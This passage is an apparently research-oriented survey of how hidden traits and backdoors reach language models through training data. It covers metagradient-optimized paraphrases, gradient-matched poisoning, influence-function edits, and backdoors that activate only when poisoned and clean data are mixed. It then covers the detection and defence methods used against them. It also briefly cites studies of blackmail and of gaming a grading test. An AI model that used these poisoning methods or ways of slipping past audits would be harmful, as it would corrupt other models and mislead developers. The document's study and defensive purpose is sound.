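1. The generator, which starts as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, writes four short paraphrases of each of many Wikipedia articles.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the paraphrases.
3. The researchers measure Φ on the trained copy and compute its derivative with respect to each paraphrase's weight.
4. They update the generator so that paraphrases with higher rewards than the others of the same article become more likely.

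The generator is prompted only to rephrase the article and keep its content, so its only information about the target comes from the rewards.

The method treats a change in a text's probability as if it were a change in the text's weight. If the generator becomes slightly more likely to write a text, that text appears slightly more often in the datasets, and on average this changes the training gradient just as a slightly larger weight would. The two differ in how much random variation they add to training. A theorem limits the resulting error. Let F be the true objective, as a function of the generator's weights, and let F′ be the substitute, in which the texts stay fixed and only their weights change. Then

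sup ‖∇F − ∇F′‖ = O( η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT) )

where η is the target model's learning rate, B is its batch size and T is its number of training steps. The substitute gradient is therefore close to the true one when the learning rate is small compared with 1/T, and large batches help.

The guarantee covers only the direction of each update, not whether the generator ever reaches its target. Its formula leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the size of the error in any actual run. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on a convex loss, but the experiments trained neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and succeeded only with Adam. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

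### Five targets

| Target | Target model | Result with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| A 21 × 21 QR code in the output weights | GPT-2 | A phone could scan the code |
| The number "67", drawn with 6 × 7 weights | GPT-2 | All 42 pixels correct |
| A smaller norm for the whole output matrix | GPT-2 | The norm fell slightly |
| Lower loss on stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian | Llama 3.2 Instruct | The generator switched to the right language |
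| Lower loss on one 32-character identifier | Llama 3.2 Instruct | The generator wrote the identifier |

The QR code occupies 441 of the roughly 38.6 million weights in GPT-2's output matrix. Each weight represents one pixel, which is black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered the weight. The code appears only after subtracting the original weights, so someone who inspected the trained model alone would not see it. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment once and did not test the generator separately on new articles. They did run that test for the "67", where the first run came close and a second run, with a different sample of articles, got every pixel right.

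They also tried simpler rewards for the language targets, such as similarity to the target stories or a language classifier's confidence that the text was in the right language, but none worked reliably. With the classifier as the reward for Spanish, the generator ended up endlessly repeating the word "año". With metagradients, it first adopted the style of the stories and later switched to Spanish, and its output stayed varied.

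### Why Adam worked and plain gradient descent did not

Every success in the table depended on training the target model with Adam when computing the metagradients. The generators failed with plain gradient descent, even though the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. In one test, data from a generator whose rewards came from plain gradient descent still failed when the researchers trained the final model with Adam.

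For a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward is just a dot product between two gradients:

rᵢ = −η ∇Φ · ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

where ℓ(xᵢ) is the loss on text i. Adam's rescaling adds further terms even in a single step. Thrush and colleagues conclude that rewards have to reflect the optimizer, which the usual methods of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data ignore.

They don't explain why the extra terms matter so much, but the loss for the pixel patterns suggests one possible reason:

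mean[ ln(1 + exp(−20 · Y · ΔP)) ]

Here Y is +1 or −1 for each pixel and ΔP is the change in the corresponding weight. At their learning rate of 0.000005, Adam can move a weight by only about 0.0005 in 96 steps. The loss is almost linear for changes that small, so it depends on the total movement in the right directions, not the number of correct pixels. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with large gradients could supply most of that movement while the other pixels stayed wrong. Adam moves all the weights by more similar amounts, so the generator has to get more pixels right. Blank and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Adam's advantage with number sequences.

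The dot product is still useful for some purposes, though. Long and Paulo used a closely related quantity to choose which random numbers to mask, and this greatly increased their students' preference for elephants.

The number of simulated training steps mattered less than the optimizer. Thrush and colleagues computed rewards from 1, 8 or 96 steps, kept the total number of paraphrases equal, and always tested the generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. Only the 96-step rewards produced a perfect "67", but overall the number of steps was only weakly related to success. More steps mainly made progress steadier. For the weight norm, one-step rewards stopped helping early. The language and identifier targets succeeded with a single step, the most the researchers could run with the larger target model.

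### Readable text and other models

The paraphrases that produced the "67" were mostly coherent. Thrush and colleagues print several versions of an article about Timo Gottschalk, a rally co-driver. Some contain glitches, such as "Voyaging toByteArray.round the ubiquitous Dakar Rally". This one comes from very early in the generator's training, so it may be due more to random sampling from a small model than to the hidden pattern. Another version invents a career for Gottschalk as a firefighter, and in another the generator replied that it had not received an article. A reader might reject this text as sloppy but could not find the "67" in it.

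The other targets were easier to notice. The text that reduced the weight norm soon became a jumble of unrelated words, and the Spanish stories and the identifier were plainly visible.

This suggests that the method would have difficulty transmitting a trait covertly. A preference for owls could be a target, since the log-probability of the answer "owl" is differentiable. But the objective doesn't reward secrecy, and the easiest way to make a student like owls is probably to write about owls, just as the easiest way to teach Spanish was to write Spanish. The "67" stayed hidden because no ordinary sentence is about a patch of GPT-2's weights. To hide a preference, someone would have to add a penalty or a filter for overt text, which Thrush and colleagues did not try. They also did not target any trait of the generator or of another teacher.

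They also had full access to the target model, including its weights and exact training procedure. Their only test on another model used the language data. They trained Llama 3.2 Base on 10 million tokens from generators they had optimized for Llama 3.2 Instruct, then measured its perplexity on held-out stories (lower means better predictions).

| Training data for Llama 3.2 Base | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
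|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 163.0 | 65.1 | 89.3 |
| Paraphrases from the original generator | 89.5 | 144.8 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| Generator optimized with Adam | 35.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 24.0 |
| Generator optimized with plain gradient descent | 61.3 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 53.7 |
| Real stories in the target language | 30.4 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 18.7 |

The benefit clearly carried over, but this is weak evidence for hidden transfer. The Instruct model is a further-trained version of the Base model, and Spanish text would improve almost any model's Spanish. The row for plain gradient descent is more puzzling because those generators had not learned to write in the target language, yet their text still helped considerably. Perhaps the text had picked up the style of the stories.

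Nobody tested whether the paraphrases would draw a "67" in a model other than GPT-2. That result seems unlikely, because the same corner of another model's output matrix would have no particular relationship to that corner of GPT-2's.

### Poisoning images by matching gradients

Cruder methods than metagradients have been tested more on students other than the network used to make the data. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture, for example by calling a certain otter a dog. They perturbed a few training pictures of dogs, without changing the labels, so that the pictures' combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the otter labelled "dog". A network that trained on these pictures then also learned to call the otter a dog. The method requires only one trained network and no differentiation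 through the training run. Changing 0.05% of ImageNet's training pictures, by at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value, worked on 80% of newly initialized ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, pictures optimized against a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Optimizing against two networks of each type raised the VGG11 rate to 35%. As with the relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues, the students did not need the same starting weights as the network used to make the data.

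### A secret response planted during pre-training

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, brought gradient matching to language models. They chose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of between one and ten, then optimized other sequences x to maximize

cos( ∇L(secret response given secret prompt), ∇L(x) )

where both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Tokens are discrete, so they optimized a probability distribution over tokens at each position and sampled the final text from it. They scattered these sequences through a pre-training corpus, where they made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and trained new models from different random weights on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The full secret never appeared in the corpus, but the models learned to favour the secret response after the secret prompt. Their scores on standard benchmarks did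 not change noticeably.

The method is intended to let a dataset's owner check whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's ℓ most likely predictions. Because the owner chose the response at random, a model that never saw the data would include any given token with probability ℓ/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 49,136 and ℓ = 10, the probability that all five tokens of a response would be among the top ten predictions by chance is (10/49,136)⁵, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Bouaziz and colleagues obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ using four secrets and a model with 1.4 billion weights. The test needs only the model's top predictions, which some commercial services provide.

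The sequences also worked across model sizes. On a model with 135 million weights, sequences optimized on a model of the same size gave a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁴, while sequences optimized on the 1.4-billion-weight model gave 3 × 10⁻¹¹. So the data can work on a student whose weights differ, even in number, from those of the model used to optimize it. However, all these models shared a tokenizer and general design, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't know whether the sequences would work with a different tokenizer.

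This transfer may have been easy partly because the sequences were less indirect than they seem. The example that Bouaziz and colleagues print contains fragments of its secret, including "fulfil" and "Hop Walter". Any model with the same tokenizer could learn something from such fragments, whatever its starting weights. The fragments can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler method that just paired prompt tokens with response tokens worked much less well. On the 360-million-weight model, its best p-value was 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for gradient matching.

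The secret is covert only in a limited sense. A reader could not easily work out the prompt and response from the sequences, but would immediately see that the text was gibberish. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rejected every sequence. A random response to a random prompt is also very different from a trait, which would show up in ordinary conversations.

Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives the fine-tuning that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence from a more direct kind of poisoning, in which researchers mixed public comments favouring one entity over another into the pre-training data. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. An optimized signal might be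 more or less durable than open propaganda, but developers could not count on fine-tuning to remove all of it.

### Editing documents with influence functions

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, edited existing documents instead of generating new ones. They estimated the effect of an edit δ to a training document z with an influence function, a shortcut that avoids going back through the training run:

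Δf ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇_z ∇_θ L(z, θ)] δ

The formula reads from right to left. The edit changes the document's gradient, H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the trained weights θ, and ∇f converts that into a change in the measured behaviour f. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and n is the number of documents. The formula assumes that training has converged to a minimum and that the edit is small.

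On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 training images and retrained the classifier for one epoch (one pass through the data). The probability of the wrong answer they had chosen rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the share of experiments in which it was the classifier's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. The effect transferred only weakly between two architectures. It also faded when they retrained for longer, which would be a problem for anyone who cannot control how a student trains.

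Text was much harder. They tried to make a small model trained on children's stories predict one animal instead of another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They changed about a tenth of the tokens in 100 stories, so that "Once upon a time there was" became "Once upon a stern there one". The probability of the intended animal usually rose a little, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of positions. In a separate experiment with simple ciphers, the method worked best at strengthening tendencies the model already had, which is similar to what Syla and Li suggest about subliminal learning.

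Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found another reason to doubt such estimates for language models. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models, they doubled the weight of these examples or deleted them, changes whose effects influence functions are supposed to predict. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in the same examples with open refusals had a much stronger effect, but any reader would notice the refusals.

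This is consistent with the QR-code result, because Luo and colleagues made one large change based on an approximate derivative, whereas Thrush and colleagues made hundreds of small updates and recomputed exact derivatives after each one. But it means someone who lacks the resources to differentiate through the student's training may have much less control over what the student learns.

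## Detecting a hidden trait in a dataset or a trained student

A developer who suspects a hidden trait can look for it in the training data alone, in the data using the base model, or in the student after training. Most methods that work require the base model, and most of those also require a good guess about what the trait is.

### Reading examples and testing the whole dataset

Reading fails partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a defender can score each list of numbers, for instance by how often it contains digits that an owl-loving teacher favours, and the teacher's preference raises the average score by 0.02 standard deviations. Given one list from the owl-loving teacher and one from a neutral teacher, someone who always picked the higher score would be right about 50.6% of the time. Over 10,000 lists, though, chance moves the average by only about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 standard deviations,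 so the expected result is

z = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2

A test with a 5% false-positive rate would then detect the owl dataset about 64% of the time. With 62,500 lists, the expected z is 5, and the test would almost always detect it.

This assumes the defender knows the average score of clean data exactly. If they have to estimate it from another 10,000 lists, the expected z falls to 1.4. It also assumes they know which score to compute. A score designed to detect a teacher promoting owls may not change at all if the teacher was promoting a politician.

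Filters usually judge examples one at a time, so they have the same weakness as reading the data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits that Google's Gemini model shows after supervised fine-tuning alone: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For date confusion and blackmail, they could remove the trait by having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts, but not by deleting those prompts. Perhaps the remaining examples also carried the trait, and the new teacher's answers counteracted it. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples, or which features of them, were responsible.

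In 2026, Draganov and colleagues found no data-level defence that worked reliably against one covert poisoning method, even though they tested defences that *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* calls unrealistically strong.

Checking that the content is correct can also miss a hidden trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It Like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) studied faithful paraphrases, which keep the meaning of the original text and let the teacher choose only the wording. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, cite the study as evidence that a trait can survive such rewriting when teacher and student are the same model. Blank and colleagues found a similar result with paraphrased instructions. A fact-checker could therefore compare every paraphrase with its source, approve the whole dataset and still miss the trait.

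Sometimes the text itself contains no signal to detect. For example, Long and Paulo put their signal entirely in the choice of which random numbers to mask.

### Scoring the data with the base model

A defender who has the base model can use its probabilities as the score. Liu and colleagues define the preference gap of a response r to a prompt p as

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − (1/K) Σₖ log P(r | neutral prompt k, p)

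where K is the number of neutral system prompts. This is close to the score that logit-linear selection would use for ordinary data, applied here to diagnosis.

On average, a model's responses are more likely under the prompt that produced them than under another prompt. The expected gap is therefore positive if the model wrote the responses under the trait prompt, and negative if it wrote them under the single neutral prompt that the defender uses for comparison. In principle, the sign of the average gap over a large dataset distinguishes the two cases. For data from people or another model, zero is not a natural threshold, and the defender would need comparable clean data to set one.

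Liu and colleagues used the gap to explain how a student acquires a trait, and their results show why single examples are uninformative. They measured how far one training step on each of 1,000 examples moved a student towards the trait, and found a correlation with the example's gap of between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Ten students is a small sample, and a higher correlation is expected because averages are nearly always less noisy than individual measurements. That reduction in noise is also the reason for testing the whole set.

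How well the gap predicts behaviour depends on the model. In Qwen, students trained on high-gap examples clearly acquired more of the trait than students trained on low-gap ones. In Llama, only the highest-gap group of the six produced a stronger owl preference, and the groups differed little on malicious answers.

Data with a large gap can also fail to transmit the trait. Liu and colleagues used Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers to generate 40,000 number sequences each, then used each student's base model to select the 10,000 with the largest gaps. Students trained on sequences from another model family named owls in 0.8% to 2.1% of answers, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% for students trained on sequences from their own model. Yet in five of the six cross-family cases, the selected sequences had a higher average gap than those from the student's own model. Early updates sometimes moved the student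 towards owls, but the shift did not last.

### Searching for a prompt that explains the dataset

The preference gap tests one guess at a time. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a method that needs no guess. It searches for the system prompt that would have made the base model most likely to write the dataset.

If a teacher wrote answers y to queries x under a system prompt s*, the expected loss of the same model under another prompt s is

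E[−log p(y | x, s)] = H + E_x[ D( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) ) ]

where H is the average entropy of the teacher's answers and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. H does not depend on s, and D is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can do better. Under mild conditions, every other prompt does strictly worse. The argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled at temperature 1, and experimenters usually violate at least one of these conditions. Finding the best prompt exactly is also far too hard, so Hu and colleagues look for one with a similar meaning:

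1. They replace the system prompt with 128 freely adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, and train the vectors to predict the dataset while the model's weights stay fixed.
2. They ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, and it answers in ordinary words.
3. Since these answers are unreliable, they build the text sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposes 16 continuations for each of four drafts. The researchers score every draft on 256 training examples and keep the best four.

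They tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal.

| System prompt | Loss on unseen sequences | Recovered prompts that name the animal | Answers that name the animal under the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
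| GBDA, a search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| OPRO, prompts proposed by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

The OPRO result is direct evidence that reading the data is a poor way to find the trait. GPT-5.4-mini saw examples from the dataset along with the scores of its earlier proposals, and for the cat data it suggested a prompt about being a strict solver of number puzzles. A low loss isn't enough to identify the trait either, because GBDA's prompts predicted the numbers well but were gibberish. The important step seems to be having the model put a soft prompt into words. The sentence-by-sentence search added little here, since picking the best of many complete answers also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

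SALVE could also identify the animal in data that had almost no effect on a student, as with two Llama models. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training was a poor way to learn something like a system prompt, so they changed it. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. In another, they trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. Both changes strengthened transfer, and the Llama students acquired preferences from their teachers. A student that shows no trait is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is safe, because different training settings might transmit the trait.

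For preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, the researchers used the DPO loss instead. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models on pairs selected for sycophancy and for misalignment. One language model read each recovered prompt and made five predictions about how training on the data would change behaviour, and a second judged whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt from which the predicting model could usually identify the trait, even though four of the five models had not been used to select the data. On randomly chosen pairs, the success rate was close to zero.

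The recovered prompts still need careful reading. One for sycophancy, from OLMo-3-7B, began with a promise to compliment the user and then digressed into being judgmental about carbs. Others switched into Chinese. Some runs failed, so a single run that finds nothing doesn't show that the data has no hidden trait. One prompt may also capture only the strongest of several hidden effects. Hu and colleagues did recover traits from mixtures with unrelated data and from steered teachers, but all their positive cases were datasets built to have an effect.

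### How the signal's location limits an audit

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) argues that no single audit works for all traits because traits reach the student through different parts of the network. Madl locates a trait by removing or replacing one part and checking whether the trait disappears while the intended behaviour stays.

He first used the digit experiment in which a student learns from a teacher's extra outputs on noise. There he could predict transfer before training with a measure he calls coverage:

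coverage = cos(d₀, Δθ_T)

Here d₀ is the direction of the student's first update, and Δθ_T is the difference between the teacher's final and starting weights. In the notation of the first-order argument, coverage is roughly the cosine between D and JᵀJD, which is about 0.14 in the two-weight example used there. Coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's accuracy. It also separated successful from failed transfer almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. But a defender needs the teacher's weights to compute it, and an outside supplier may not provide them.

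Coverage was no longer useful in Madl's experiments on pretrained language models, where the traits consisted of favouring one token. He removed the name of a commercial entity from the training loss, so the student never trained on the name. The student's probability of producing the name on new prompts still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its previous level. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens whose output vectors resemble the name's, and learning those was enough to make the student favour the name. When Madl made the name's output vector perpendicular to these neighbours, the effect collapsed, while random edits of the same size left it intact. This is another case of token entanglement, though for a much simpler trait than a general preference for owls.

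Different models learn similar relationships between output vectors, so this kind of transfer does not depend on shared starting weights. A test that compares a student's first update with the teacher's movement therefore can't reveal the mechanism, even where the two correlate. In Qwen, coverage did no better than chance. But in experiments by Tang and colleagues, deleting animal names from the soft labels nearly stopped transfer between different models, perhaps because the deleted names included many of the neighbours that carried the signal.

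Sycophancy was the hardest case. When Madl computed the loss without the words that mark agreement or correction, the student still acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect. The trait depended mainly on the network's internal layers, and all four audits he tried in two model families failed to detect it. The training data included the situations that trigger sycophancy, so this result does not show that the trait can pass through unrelated numbers.

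Madl distinguishes three properties a test can have: it can correlate with transfer, measure something transfer depends on, and have a fixed threshold that developers could rely on for an unknown trait. Coverage has the first two in the digit experiment, but he found no test with all three in a real language model. He warns that a developer who uses a test for the wrong kind of trait will get a reassuring but meaningless result.

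### Limiting drift during training

If the developer can name the trait, they can try to block it while the student trains. Liu and colleagues think a student acquires a trait because many small updates add up along one direction, so their defence monitors movement in that direction. They record the student's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers and combine them into one number δ, which starts at zero and rises as the student comes to resemble a model with the trait prompt. Training then minimizes

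L + λ [ max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)² ]

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As long as δ stays between the two limits, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. Liu and colleagues call this corridor regularization. The table gives the average share of answers that showed the trait.

| Model and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the corridor |
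|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

Results from ordinary training varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 30 points for the whale. Still, the corridor reduced every trait in the table, and Qwen's accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 points. Llama's fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments, a more serious loss. A cruder defence, which penalizes any change in the student's outputs, lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 12 points when it suppressed malicious answers as well as the corridor did.

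The measure δ might also help detect hidden traits. Llama students of teachers that preferred cats, dogs, tigers or whales named those animals in under 1% of answers, so a behavioural test would have missed the trait, but δ had risen on average for all four animals. However, δ can also rise when students barely show the trait. When Llama trained on sequences from malicious Qwen and Gemma teachers, δ rose more than it did with a malicious Llama teacher, yet the students gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time.

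The defence covers only traits that someone thought to measure. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a trait could reach the student by another route during longer training. They cite a related method, BLOCK-EM, which suppressed misalignment in short runs, but the misalignment later returned, apparently through other pathways.

### When clean data activates a hidden trait

An auditor can also train a test student on the dataset and see how the student behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) showed that this audit can fail completely if the developer later mixes the dataset with other data.

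They told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The new student answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Neither set contained a word of German, and neither produced the behaviour on its own. The name comes from homeopathy's claim that dilution strengthens a remedy, which is pseudoscience, whereas this effect appeared in several quite different experiments:

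| Poisoned data | Behaviour in response to the trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4B | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Obsolete bird names, Qwen3-8B | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of gaming a grading test, Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
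| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names came from an 1838 book, so the effect does not require a teacher model. In the grading experiment, the system prompt used in training became the trigger. It asked the model only to pass the grading script. Developers use such prompts to keep bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversations. Under a normal prompt, the trained model behaved badly 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model, so without clean data the examples had very little effect there.

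Extra training doesn't explain the German result. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German, even after as many steps as the largest mixture took. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the names, the effect vanished in each of the nine settings they tried. It also vanished when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, which suggests that the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data.

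### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student could associate German with either. Regularization favours the task because it is a much larger feature than the name, so a smaller coefficient on it fits the data equally well. The test questions mention Michael but don't involve lists of numbers, so an association with the task doesn't show up in the answers. The clean lists contain the task without the German bias, which rules out that association, so the student associates German with the name instead.

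The predicted fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c describe the regularization, which acts like a imaginary examples with only the task and c with only the trigger, none of them showing the trait. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76%. More clean data could raise it only to 77%, because the term c/n_p depends on the number of poisoned examples.

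The model doesn't explain why Gemma could learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The language experiments also used two fairly small models and data the researchers constructed, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident.

### Auditing datasets separately

A developer who buys data from two suppliers could test a student trained on each dataset separately, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by combining them. Clarke and colleagues also worry about students that learn from several specialized teachers. If one teacher has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger, while the other teachers supply examples without the trait. They suggest removing features that identify the source, such as templates or tags, before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

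Testing only the mixture isn't a full solution, because dilution weakens a statistical test. If each of 5,000 poisoned lists has a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, the expected z is 1.4 for those lists alone. With 100,000 clean lists added it is

z = 0.02 × 5,000 / √105,000 ≈ 0.3

The same clean data that strengthens the backdoor also makes it harder to find by averaging. It seems sensible to run statistical tests on each source separately and to train test students on the final mixture. SALVE might also help because it can recover traits from data that don't affect a student, but it hasn't been tested on these trigger-dependent mixtures.

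### Examining a finished student

Someone who downloads a model may have no access to its training data. The easiest test is to ask the model questions, but this can miss a preference that depends on the system prompt, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless someone happens to use the trigger.

An auditor who has the original base model can compare it with the student to see what training changed. In this way, Feng and colleagues traced a preference to a student's LoRA correction, and Morgulis and Hewitt traced one to a student's activations. Madl's tool distill-lint compares a student with its base to find tokens that have become unusually likely. It then tests whether similar output vectors carry the change and, if so, can remove it without retraining. The tool can find favoured words, but a clean result is no evidence against a trait like sycophancy or a backdoor in the internal layers.

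Searching for backdoors in general is harder. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. In the report *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations. A direction built from general questions about hidden behaviour worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

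### False alarms, cost and guessing the trait

A defender who doesn't know the trait can test many candidates, but some will look suspicious by chance. If they test 1,000 independent traits on a clean dataset and flag every z-score above 2, they should expect about 23 false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm below 5% requires a threshold of about 3.9. For a trait that causes a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, the expected z-score reaches that threshold at about 38,000 examples, and a test of that size still misses the trait half the time.

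Besides chance, differences in topic, length or formatting between two datasets can cause false alarms, because a test with enough examples will detect those too. Madl deals with this by training clean placebo students and setting the tool's threshold from the changes he finds in them. This approach is sound, but each placebo requires another training run.

Testing guesses also takes a lot of compute. Computing the preference gap for 1,000 traits on 10,000 examples means scoring 10 million combinations of prompt and example, plus the neutral scores. After training the soft prompt, a SALVE run scores at most 4 × 16 × 12 = 768 drafts on 256 examples each, or about 197,000 combinations. Even several runs require much less scoring than a long list of guesses, and they can find a trait that nobody thought to list. But someone still has to decide which parts of a recovered prompt describe the data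 and which have no basis in it.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 26 November 2026) reports that its unsupervised method, GradDiff, can identify the hidden trait in the poisoned datasets of Draganov and colleagues. GradDiff is another method that may not require a guess.

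## Records of where data and models came from

Developers can detect a hidden trait more easily if they know which model wrote the data and what instructions that model had. A provenance record, which lists the people, models and selection steps behind a dataset or model, could supply this information. It could also prevent some transfer by helping developers avoid teachers that share a base model with the student.

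### What to record

To help with the signals in these experiments, a record would need to cover:

- the exact model that wrote, labelled or scored the examples, and its base model
- the teacher's system prompts, fine-tuning data and steering vectors
- the filters and selection rules, including any model that applied them, its system prompt and the examples it rejected
- any weights or masks that change how much each example counts in training
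- a signature that reveals whether anyone has changed the files since

Recording only the prompts would not be enough, because a teacher can also get its trait from fine-tuning or a steering vector, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out.

The rejected examples are useful because they let an auditor train a control student on a random subset of the original data.

The record also has to include models that only give scores. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), students wrote all their own answers to coding and maths problems and an evaluating model returned only a score for each, so the training data contained none of the evaluator's text. The evaluator had secret instructions to favour one of two acceptable styles or methods, such as top-down over bottom-up dynamic programming. An answer that was good enough gained 5% of the maximum score if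 it used the favoured option and lost 5% if it used the other. In eight tests of a single preference, the students' correct answers followed it 6 to 65 percentage points more often than those of students trained with ordinary scores. Preferences also passed from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Qwen student, so the evaluator and student need not be related.

### What a signature proves

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how suppliers sign a model. Software computes a cryptographic hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the supplier signs. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Users can later recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest.

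Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a software library for signing models in April 2025 and named datasets as a future extension. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented an industry standard for signing models. NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs have adopted the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extended the method to datasets.

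A signature would reveal whether someone had added gradient-matched sequences to a corpus after its owner signed it. But it doesn't show that the data was clean when it was signed, and a supplier can sign a false record.

Signing a model's files doesn't link the model to its training data. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore, a widely used signing system, does not cover where training data came from. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, can describe a model's lineage but don't cryptographically verify it. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's outputs. This would make the history harder to alter later, but someone would still have to enter it truthfully.

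### How far a complete record would help

| Hidden signal | Entry that could expose it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a teacher with a trait | The teacher's base model, prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors | Train a student with a different base |
| Ordinary text from a teacher with a trait | The same entries | Reject the data, since a different base may not help |
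| Selected preference pairs | The selecting model, its prompt and the rejected pairs | Use a random subset instead |
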